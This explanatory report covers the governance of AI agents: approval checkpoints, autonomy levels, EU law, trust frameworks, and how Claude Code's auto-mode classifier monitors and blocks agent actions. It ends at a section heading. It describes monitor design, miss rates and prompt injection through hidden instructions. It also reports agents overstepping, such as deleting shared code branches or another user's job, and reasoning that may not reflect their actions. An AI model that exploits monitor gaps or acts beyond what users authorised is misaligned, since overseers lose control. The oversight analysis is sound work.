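# Governing AI agents in organisations: human oversight, incident playbooks and trust frameworks

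## What changes when software acts on its own

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, using tools such as code, databases or payment services. While a chatbot can draft a refund policy, an agent with access to the billing system can also issue the refunds. Organisations use agents to repair software, handle support requests, update customer records and make payments, often with nobody checking each step. Governing agents means deciding who approves or supervises their actions, what happens when they go wrong, and who bears the consequences. These decisions fall to the deployer, which is the organisation that uses an agent, whether or not it built the agent. They also fall to the laboratories that build the underlying models, because they run agents in their own research and engineering.

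### The parts of an agent

Researchers and companies have no agreed definition of an agent, but most agents have the same parts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists them. The central part is a model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. Instructions in ordinary language define the agent's role and the limits on its behaviour. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. Tools let the agent affect other systems, for example by writing to a file or making a payment.

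These parts work in a loop. The model produces a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which produces the next request. The loop runs until the agent reaches its goal, meets an obstacle or hits a limit. Because each request depends on earlier results, later rounds can build on an error made in an earlier one. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain agent that invents a stock figure early on and then orders far too much or too little based on it.

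Two further parts, controls and logs, exist for safety. Controls restrict the agent: access controls limit what it may see, use or change; guardrails check its behaviour for unsafe instructions or policy breaches; and approval requirements make it wait until a person agrees. Logs record its actions so that people can later reconstruct what happened.

An agent's action space is everything it is able to do, which depends on its tools and the permissions it has for them. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself, without a person's involvement, how to reach its goal. The two can vary separately, as IMDA illustrates with a software engineering agent. When both are low, the agent can list the files in a directory but needs approval to open any of them, and it cannot change files or reach the web. If only its autonomy is raised, it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but still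 cannot change anything. If only its action space is enlarged, it can browse the web and modify files, but either a person approves each step or it follows a fixed sequence of steps. When both are high, it browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases the result by itself.

IMDA counts autonomy among the factors that make a failure more likely, and the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among those that make a failure worse. A deployer can reduce risk by limiting the agent's autonomy or by restricting its actions, but neither is a good substitute for the other. If an agent has permission to delete a customer database, an approval step may make mistaken deletions rarer, but one that somebody wrongly approves does just as much damage. The actions available to some agents are also hard to list. A "computer use" agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, so it can do nearly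 anything an employee could do at the same machine.

### Five levels of autonomy

There are several scales of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, has the plainest labels. It names each level after the role left to the person. To show that the levels do not depend on the agent's capability, the essay uses the same model, tools and task at every level. The task is a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

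| Level | Person's role | How the research report gets written | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents on request | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan; the agent reads the literature while the person analyses the data | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
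| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the person which topics deserve a closer look | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Grant or refuse, and choose beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent turns the original request into a finished report | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

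The difference between consultant and approver is the easiest to miss. A level 3 agent might ask the person what the report should look like, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the person to confirm it. The approver so does less thinking than the consultant, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4.

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision. A highly capable agent can have little autonomy if its developer makes it consult somebody before every action, and a weak one can run unsupervised on a narrow task. This is correct, but developers are usually under pressure to allow more autonomy, because an agent that could finish a job overnight is worth less to its owner if it stops every few minutes for approval.

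A level number also doesn't establish that a human is overseeing the agent. In this scheme the "user" may itself be another AI agent, so an agent at the approver level does not necessarily have a human approver. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes another scale that uses "consultant" and "collaborator" for the AI's role, whereas Feng and colleagues use them for the person's. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, proposes six levels, beginning at zero with systems that only inform people. His scale separates approval of each action from approval of a whole plan, which the agent then carries out unaided. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, estimates from conversations and industry surveys that most organisations deploying agents have no formal classification. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework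 (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the Knight scale's five levels unchanged.

### What organisations already had

Most organisations that deploy AI agents already have some way of checking what their AI systems produce, a plan for security breaches, and rules about which employees can access which systems. Each of these practices relies on an assumption that held well enough before agents were introduced.

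Checks on AI systems developed around outputs, such as a score, a forecast or a draft, that a person then decided how to use. Reavis puts most traditional AI in this category and notes that its controls focus on output quality and preventing information leaks. A lender, for example, can check a credit model by testing its scores for accuracy and bias, because a loan officer decides whether to make the loan. Legislation rests on the same assumption. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the European Union's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents challenge rules written for static products that affect the world only through human users.

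In an experiment published in 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending-machine shop in the company's office, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it lost money because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked for them. An improved version did better at Anthropic but lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The discounts were harder to recognise as mistakes than the fish, because each one could pass for ordinary customer service and the loss only showed across the whole series. A reviewer who checks outputs one at a time is likely to miss such a pattern, and by the time of the review the sale has already gone through.

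Security incident response is the practice of detecting a breach, isolating the affected machines, removing the intruder and restoring what was lost. It assumes a human adversary. Even malware that spreads by itself fits this assumption, because somebody wrote it to do harm and it arrives as foreign code. An agent that deletes the wrong records may have no adversary behind it. It uses valid credentials to do a task somebody gave it, and its activity can look normal. Responders then have no intruder to remove, and alarms designed to detect stolen passwords and unfamiliar logins may not go off. In a prompt injection, there is an attacker, who hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, but the agent does the damage with its own permissions. Much of the old practice still applies, especially backups and isolation, but responders need different warning signs and can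 have less time to act. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for oversight to stop an unauthorised action before it causes harm.

A company gives an employee account permissions that suit the job. These are usually wider than any single task requires, because adjusting them for every task would be tedious. The company relies on training, professional habit and the threat of dismissal to trust the employee with the extra access. An agent that works through the employee's account gets the same permissions without these restraints, since nobody can discipline it. The company can punish the employee who started the agent, but this deters only mistakes that the employee could have foreseen. Written policy is similarly limited. As Reavis observes, a rule that an agent should modify only test systems means nothing if the agent has working access to the live ones.

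### How long agents run, and who uses them

Most stretches of unattended work by agents are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, in which a single prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Both sets of figures cover interactive sessions, in which a person types the prompts. They exclude automated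 runs, which make up a substantial share of use, so they probably understate how long agents go without supervision.

At the other end of the range, one developer timed a night in which agents built 11 features for a phone app over 14.6 hours (Blahunka, 2026, *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*). The model was at work for only 26% of that time, and the rest went on running tools and waiting, so an agent's running time overstates how much it decides. More strikingly, the approver was also an AI system. This managing agent approved each plan and merged the finished work after two AI reviewers had checked each change.

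Agents are also completing longer tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 agents working without human intervention finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. An agent may need far less time than a person, or far more. Even among the two-to-four-hour tasks, more than half either needed human help or were left unfinished.

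Use of AI agents is growing quickly but unevenly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that active users of OpenAI's agent Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that over 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. In a McKinsey survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from companies with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, which includes very small firms, found that 16% of businesses use any AI and 7% of those use agents, or about one business in a hundred.

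Most of what agents do is also fairly harmless. Anthropic reports that in a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its business customers, almost half concerned software engineering, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 calls. These are rough estimates, because Claude classified the calls with a limited view of the customers' systems.

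Companies seem unsure how much autonomy to give AI agents. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of them already let some changes reach live systems with only automated checks, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The drop may partly reflect who responded, but it does not suggest a settled consensus.

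There are five competing views on what organisations should rely on most to govern agents: human approval of consequential actions, giving agents autonomy only as evidence supports it, fixed technical limits on what agents can do, preparation for failure, and proof from outside the organisation, such as standards and certificates. The choice depends largely on whether reviewers catch dangerous actions, whether organisations stop failures in time, and who is accountable for the harm.

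## The case for human approval of consequential actions

An approval checkpoint requires an agent to stop until a person approves its next action. The case for checkpoints is strongest when an action is high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. Limiting checkpoints to these actions leaves the agent free to do everything else alone.

The main argument for requiring human approval is that some harm cannot be undone. If an agent mislabels a support ticket, somebody can relabel it in a few minutes, but if it deletes the only copy of a database, no later review will bring the data back. An unnecessary approval request takes a reviewer a minute or two and delays the task, whereas failing to ask can lead to the whole loss. A checkpoint also cancels the agent's speed advantage, because the agent does nothing until the reviewer answers. Without one, a person watching the agent has to notice a mistake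 and react before its next step.

A reviewer who is no more reliable than the agent can still catch its mistakes, as long as the two make different ones. Suppose that one in every 200 payments an agent proposes is wrong, and that the reviewer misses one wrong payment in five. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's, only one payment in 1,000 is both wrong and approved. People often know things that the agent doesn't, for example that a customer is suing the company. They may also notice an attack that the agent misses. If instructions hidden in an invoice deceive the agent, the reviewer still sees a request to send $9,000 to an unfamiliar account. The calculation no longer holds if the reviewer relies on the agent's description of the payment, because whatever misled the agent can then mislead the reviewer too.

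Unusual actions should require human approval even when the stakes look modest. Tests and a good track record show how an agent behaves in situations like those it has already met, but they are weak evidence of how it will behave in others.

The other argument for approval is that it identifies who made a decision. When a person has approved a payment or rejected a job applicant, those affected can ask what that person knew and why they made that decision. Without a checkpoint, they may find only a general permission that somebody gave the agent months earlier. IMDA holds that the organisations deploying agents, and the people overseeing them, remain accountable for what the agents do. A checkpoint ties that accountability to a specific decision, provided that the approver had the time, information and authority to refuse; otherwise, it gives the organisation little more than somebody to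 blame.

### Choosing where the agent must stop

Under section 2.2.2 of IMDA's framework (version 1.5, May 2026), the organisation defines checkpoints for human approval, trains and audits the people who staff them, and adds automated monitoring.

IMDA suggests four grounds for a checkpoint:

- High stakes: the agent is about to edit sensitive data, make a final decision in a field such as healthcare or law, or do something that may create legal liability.
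- Irreversibility: it is about to delete data permanently, send a message or make a payment.
- Atypical behaviour: it tries to open a database outside its work, or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- The user's own limits: a cautious user may want to approve any purchase above a certain amount, even if the organisation does not require it.

To apply these, a deployer needs a list of what the agent can do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that the first compliance task for companies that provide agents is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. Deployers can use the same inventory to choose checkpoints, since they can't put one before an action they have overlooked. To identify atypical behaviour, they also need a record of ordinary behaviour. For example, a rule about routes twice the median length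 works only once the deployer has recorded enough ordinary routes to know the median.

The deployer also has to decide how to make the agent stop for approval. A prompt can instruct the agent to ask before making a payment, but the agent may not follow the instruction. A payment tool that requires a person's consent blocks the payment even if the agent does not ask. IMDA generally prefers fixed controls like this, and it recommends testing before launch whether an agent sends actions for approval when it should.

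### Requests that people can judge

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear, because a reviewer given pages of logs will struggle to find what matters. The request should make the risk plain and may include a confidence score. The score deserves some caution if it comes from the model that proposed the action, because it may reflect the same error.

The form of the reviewer's response should vary with the action. A simple yes or no is enough for a request to access a database. For a plan with many steps, the reviewer may do better to edit the plan before the agent starts, since rejecting it outright gives the agent little guidance. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that the organisation can require a written justification for either decision. Approving an action then takes as much effort as rejecting it, and later investigators have a record of the reviewer's reasons.

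Training covers typical agent failures, such as inconsistent reasoning or reliance on an expired policy. IMDA warns reviewers that the reasoning many models write out before they act may not faithfully explain the action. A persuasive rationale is therefore a poor substitute for checking the facts. Reviewers also need to know the subject, since someone who cannot program is not qualified to approve software that an agent wrote for them.

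### Checking the reviewers

Version 1.5 of the framework, which followed comments from more than 60 companies, added two measures of whether reviewers are still paying attention. The override rate is how often they reject or change what the agent proposes, and a low rate may mean they approve everything. The response time is how long they take to decide, and very quick decisions may point to fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

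A low override rate can mean that reviewers are inattentive or that the agent makes few mistakes. Suppose a reviewer handles 120 requests a day, of which one in 100 is wrong. Even a perfect reviewer has a 30% chance of finding nothing to reject on a given day, but the chance falls to about 0.2% over a five-day week, so a week without a rejection would be a clear warning. If the agent improves until only one request in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer has a 55% chance of rejecting nothing all week, and a week without a rejection is little evidence of inattention. The override rate therefore becomes less informative as the agent improves, which is also when reviewers have most reason to relax. An auditor can address this by planting requests that should be rejected.

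Automated monitoring covers the actions that no checkpoint catches. IMDA's examples include alerts for attempts at unauthorised access or repeated failures to use a tool, statistical detection of odd sequences of actions, and agents that monitor other agents. IMDA also recommends denying an action by default if the agent cannot reach a reviewer, or if the action is of a new kind for which the organisation has no approval policy.

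Requiring an agent to stop and wait for human approval is right for payments and deletions, where a delay rarely does much damage. It is less safe when the agent is halfway through moving a database, because stopping there may leave the data split between two systems. The deployer should require approval before the move begins, or give the agent a safe way to back out.

### A coding assistant and a recruitment system

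Two of IMDA's case studies show how companies apply this advice. Engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent use CodeBuddy, a coding agent that can plan, write, test and release software. By default, the approval it needs depends on the type of action.

| Action | Approval by default | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files and listing folders | Not needed | – |
| Editing files | Needed | Until the session ends |
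| Running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system | Needed | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Fetching material from the web | Needed | No duration given |
| Using outside tools through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools | Depends on rules that allow, ask or deny | Set by the rules; each newly connected server also needs a trust check at first use |

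Users and organisations can change the default for each project. A prototype with no access to live systems may justify letting the agent edit freely, while a project with access to passwords or customer data calls for stricter settings.

Approval lasts longest for shell commands, even though they can do nearly anything on a computer, including editing files. Tencent presumably wants to spare developers who run the same few commands all day. But once a developer grants permanent approval, no person reviews the later actions it allows. Tencent partly makes up for this by monitoring for suspicious commands. For example, if a developer has approved a command that fetches a page of documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

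CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, the agent proposes to copy a database, compress the copy and save it in a backup folder. The explanation covers each step, including the need for the developer to enter a password, and describes the operation as read-only. The command does only read the original database, but it also creates a second copy of everything in it, and the explanation omits who can open the backup folder. A reviewer who relied on the "read-only" description could miss the main risk, which is access to that copy.

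X0PA, which sells recruitment software, uses agents to match, rank and interview job applicants. People decide at key stages, including the shortlist and the final selection. Recruiters see a matching score and the reasons for each ranking, and they can override the recommendation. X0PA trains recruiters to expect that the agents may misread an unusual career, assess candidates less reliably when there is little data about them, or miss aspects of how a candidate communicates in an interview. The recruiters' feedback can help improve the system.

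This training is more useful than a general warning to be careful, because it tells recruiters which candidates to look at again. But an applicant with an unusual career may still be ranked near the bottom because of the error the training describes, and a recruiter who reads only the top of the ranking before approving the shortlist rejects that applicant without having looked. IMDA gives no figures for how often people at either company refuse or change what an agent proposes, so the cases illustrate careful design but do not show how well it works.

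### What European law requires

Recruitment is one of the areas in which the European Union's AI Act will make human oversight compulsory. Under Article 14 of the Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

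- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

None of this requires a person to approve each action in advance. A deployer could in principle comply through supervision by exception, where the agent proceeds by default and people step in only when something looks wrong. Article 14 comes closest to requiring prior approval in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities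 where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

Article 26 adds duties for deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. A chart does not show that the person named had the time to review anything or the power to refuse.

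The duty concerning automation bias has a similar weakness. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much weight on providers and does too little about how design and context cause the bias. Even if a provider puts a warning in the manual, the deployer still decides how many requests a reviewer must clear in an hour.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. It can also be high-risk because it has a listed use in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Agents have no separate category. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that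 the existing definitions cover them, and that the high-risk duties apply to an agent only if its use makes it high-risk. An agent that repairs ordinary business software or refunds shoppers will usually fall outside Article 14, even if it moves large sums of money.

Under the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider could not avoid the high-risk category just by adding a person to the process. Human involvement would count only as evidence that the system's own task is minor, for instance that it only prepares material or improves work a person has finished. The Commission would assess several agents working towards one high-risk purpose as a single system, so a company could not avoid the category by splitting a hiring decision among agents that each look harmless. If a provider markets an agent as suitable for almost anything, without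 consistently excluding high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as intended for those uses too. The guidelines are still a draft, and they will not bind the courts.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to the eight areas from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies needed to assess compliance. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. For now, a company that requires human approval of its recruitment agent's actions in Europe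 does so because of other laws or its own judgement.

### What approval costs in staff time

The usual objection to human approval is that it does not scale. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. In *Spotlight on agentic AI*, the law firm Bristows warns that when people must sign off within seconds in a high-volume workflow, their approval is unlikely to be meaningful, and that at greater volumes approval may become unworkable.

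The force of the objection depends on how many actions need approval, which an invented example makes easier to see. An online retailer has an agent that issues 4,000 refunds a day, worth $230,000 in total. Of these, 2,800 are under $50 and average $20, and 1,000 are between $50 and $200 and average $90. Another 160 are between $200 and $500 and average $300, and the remaining 40 are larger and average $900. A reviewer needs three minutes to look at the order and the customer's history, and can spend six hours a day on reviews, which makes 120 reviews. The staff hours needed each day are:

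hours = refunds per day × share needing approval × minutes per review ÷ 60

| Refunds that need approval | Reviews per day | Staff hours per day | Reviewers needed | Share of the money reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 200 | 34 | 100% |
| $50 or more | 1,200 | 60 | 10 | 76% |
| $200 or more | 200 | 10 | 2 | 37% |
| $500 or more | 40 | 2 | 1, part-time | 16% |

With a threshold of $200, two people review 5% of the refunds, which account for more than a third of the money refunded. Suppose the retailer also flags 1% of the smaller refunds as unusual, for example because the customer opened the account yesterday. That adds 38 reviews a day, for a total of 238, which take 11.9 hours. Two people can still just manage this. At $30 an hour, the reviews cost $357 a day, or about nine cents for each refund the agent issues. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*,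 argues that oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after", and the cost here is small.

How much human review saves depends on how many wrong refunds the reviewers stop. Each review costs $1.50. Refunds of $200 or more average $420, so reviewing them pays for itself if it stops one wrong refund in every 280 reviewed. For refunds under $50, it would have to stop about one in 13. If reviewers catch only half of the wrong refunds, the agent would have to make twice as many mistakes for the reviews to break even. The retailer can use this calculation to set the review threshold instead of picking a round number.

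A customer who learns of a threshold on single refunds can get around it by asking for three refunds of $150 instead of one of $450, so the limit should apply to each customer's total over, say, a month. Small mistakes can also add up without any customer reaching the limit. If the agent misreads the returns policy and wrongly grants every refund under $50, the retailer loses $56,000 a day, more than the value of all the refunds between $200 and $500. Reviewers would see only the few that happened to be flagged. Approving individual actions is a poor defence against this kind of error, so the retailer would also need a cap on the daily total or regular checks of a random sample.

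Other agents probably need approval for an even smaller share of their actions. If 0.8% of the actions in coding sessions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of business customers, a developer whose prompts each set off about ten actions would see one approval request for every 12 or 13 prompts. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different groups of users, but it suggests that requests would not interrupt the developer constantly.

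The reply is weaker where almost everything an agent does is consequential. IMDA counts payments and outgoing messages as irreversible, so on a strict reading a person would have to approve all 4,000 refunds and every email to a customer. Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA describes a looser arrangement in which the agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. A busy retailer could hardly work any other way. The strict reading is practical for hiring, since even a large employer makes far fewer final selections than a retailer makes refunds.

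Staffing is tighter than it appears from the daily averages. If one of the two reviewers is ill, the other can handle only 120 of the 238 requests, and the rest wait until somebody is free. Clearing them all in six hours would leave about 90 seconds for each, half the time a proper check takes. If unreviewed requests are denied by default, customers wait for their money, which is annoying but recoverable. If a manager tells the reviewer to speed up instead, the approvals lose most of their value as a safeguard.

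Growth causes a similar problem more slowly. At 40,000 refunds a day, the same rules produce 2,380 reviews and require 20 people. A retailer with ten times the business can presumably afford them, since the review cost per refund has not changed, but companies often adopt agents so that they can grow without hiring in proportion. To keep its two reviewers, the retailer would have to send them 0.6% of refunds instead of 6%, and it would need good reason to let the agent issue the rest alone.

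## The case for widening autonomy as evidence builds up

The case for supervision by exception, in which people step in only when something looks wrong, starts with how people respond to repeated permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates do not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan contains more to disagree with, and people probably also read it more closely than they read one more command in a long series.

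Many users turn off approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips checks. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore end up with less oversight than one that requires few approvals.

Fewer requests also let reviewers spend their time where it is most useful. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 refunds that the retailer's agent issues each day are wrong. A reviewer who checks 120 at random will see one or two of the 40. If software flags 120 suspicious refunds, including 30 of the wrong ones, the same reviewer will see 25 times as many mistakes in the same six hours. The other ten will go through unreviewed, so the benefit depends on how well the software flags mistakes.

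The agent's record matters too. A company checks a new recruit's work more closely than that of an employee of ten years, and there is a similar case for letting an agent that has handled thousands of refunds correctly handle the next one without supervision.

### Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Principle 10, on human oversight, starts from the view that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It describes four forms of oversight:

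- Approval checkpoints: for example, one before a $900 refund.
- Live monitoring: a person follows the work as it happens and can interrupt.
- Batch review: a person checks a group of actions together, such as yesterday's refunds under $50.
- AI-assisted oversight: another AI system helps to check the agent's work, for example by picking out the doubtful cases.

The deployer chooses the combination based on the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. Batch review suits small refunds, because the retailer can correct a mistake the next day, but it does not suit irreversible actions.

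Principle 10 also allows the combination to change. The deployer can relax the approval requirements if an agent demonstrates reliability, so the agent earns its autonomy instead of having it from the start. Developers should use the agent's performance data to decide when this is justified. Where one agent delegates to others, whoever runs the coordinating system should oversee the whole chain.

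Some evidence suggests that people already work this way. The companion report cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved their attention from routine requests to signs of trouble. However, the contributors admit that regulation has not caught up with autonomy that varies with performance. Principle 10 also sets no threshold for how reliable an agent must be.

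### The Agentic Trust Framework

The Cloud Security Alliance does set thresholds. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) applies the security doctrine of "zero trust" to agents. Under this doctrine, no user or system gets access just because of who or where it is. Josh Woodruff, founder of MassiveScale.AI, leads the framework's development and has agreed to transfer stewardship to the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that the alliance launched. The framework has four levels, named after jobs.

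| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Minimum time before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report on it | Oversee it continuously | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Recommend actions, and carry them out once approved | Approve every action | 4 weeks |
| Senior | Carry out permitted types of action within limits | Receive a notification afterwards | 8 weeks |
| Principal | Run its own domain and refer unusual cases to people | Give strategic oversight | – |

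The promotion from Junior to Senior matters most, because people then stop approving the agent's actions in advance and step in only for exceptions. At every promotion the agent must pass five "gates": performance, security, business value, incident record and sign-off. To become Senior, a Junior agent needs more than 95% of its recommendations accepted, no critical incidents, and a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break in. The technical owner, the business owner and the security team must all agree. To become a Principal, the agent needs accuracy above 99%, tests against deliberate attacks and the approval of a risk committee.

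Demotion is quicker than promotion. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent. Under the rules in *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), an article by the compliance vendor RuleMesh, an agent returns to Intern after a critical incident, whatever level it had reached, and drops one level after three minor incidents in the same evaluation period. The evaluation also restarts if the underlying model changes. Moving down faster than up makes sense, because leaving a bad agent at too high a level can do far more harm than wasting some staff time by keeping a good one too low. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that evidence should expire, so that an old record cannot justify a new promotion. It also suggests cool-down periods to keep an agent from moving repeatedly between levels.

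The alliance describes a healthcare IT team that turned to the framework after a near miss with an automated process that had too much access. The team's new agent spent two weeks only reading and reporting. It then proposed fixes for people to approve, and they accepted more than 95% of them unchanged. This is a sensible way to introduce an agent, but the account ends with the agent still at Junior level, so it gives no evidence of how the agent would behave without human approval.

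The 95% threshold is also low for some work. If the retailer promoted an agent that got 5% of its refunds wrong, it would pay out 200 wrong refunds a day. Even at the 99% required of a Principal, it would pay out 40. The framework limits the cost of each mistake by capping the size of individual transactions, but a deployer with many transactions should set a stricter standard.

The framework has had some uptake. The alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) builds it into a wider model of agent governance. Microsoft judged in its *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) that its own toolkit for governing agents fully met 18 of the framework's 25 requirements and partly met the other seven. One gap was in demotion, where the toolkit had several ways to reduce an agent's privileges but no single controller to coordinate them.

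### How an automated reviewer works

Supervision by exception requires a way to find the exceptions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a model does this by reviewing proposed actions in place of the user. Anthropic built auto mode after incidents such as agents deleting shared code branches because they had misread an instruction.

Auto mode first lets low-risk actions through. The agent may read and search files freely because doing so cannot change anything. It may also edit files within the project, because the developer can inspect and reverse the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. Users can exempt specific commands, but auto mode suspends exemptions broad enough to let the agent run any code.

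The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks an action, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, the second reasons through the same material before deciding. Both stages see only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A separate check scans these contents before the agent reads them, and warns the agent about any apparent attempt to hijack it.

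More than 20 default rules define what to block. They cover:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation;
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging;
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unfamiliar source;
- bypassing review, or changing systems that other people share.

The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this, because the job might have belonged to someone else.

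When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route before the user is involved. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and escalates to the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, auto mode ends the process instead.

Anthropic published the following error rates:

| Type of error | Actions tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
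|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking harmless actions in employees' real work | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missing real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missing artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage spares users many pointless interruptions, but it also lets dangerous actions through more often. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The 17% figure rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

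Even at these rates, auto mode can save reviewers a lot of attention. Suppose that ten in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. Auto mode would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones, and let about two dangerous ones through. A person who reviewed every blocked action would check fewer than 50 actions instead of 10,000.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, after tests in which it did at least as well as manual approval. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans. By then it had strengthened the classifier. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, are now "hard denies", which the classifier should never approve. The classifier also checks whether code is about to go to a public or private destination.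 Its miss rate against attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 17%, which concerned an agent's own excesses. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How many clean actions are enough

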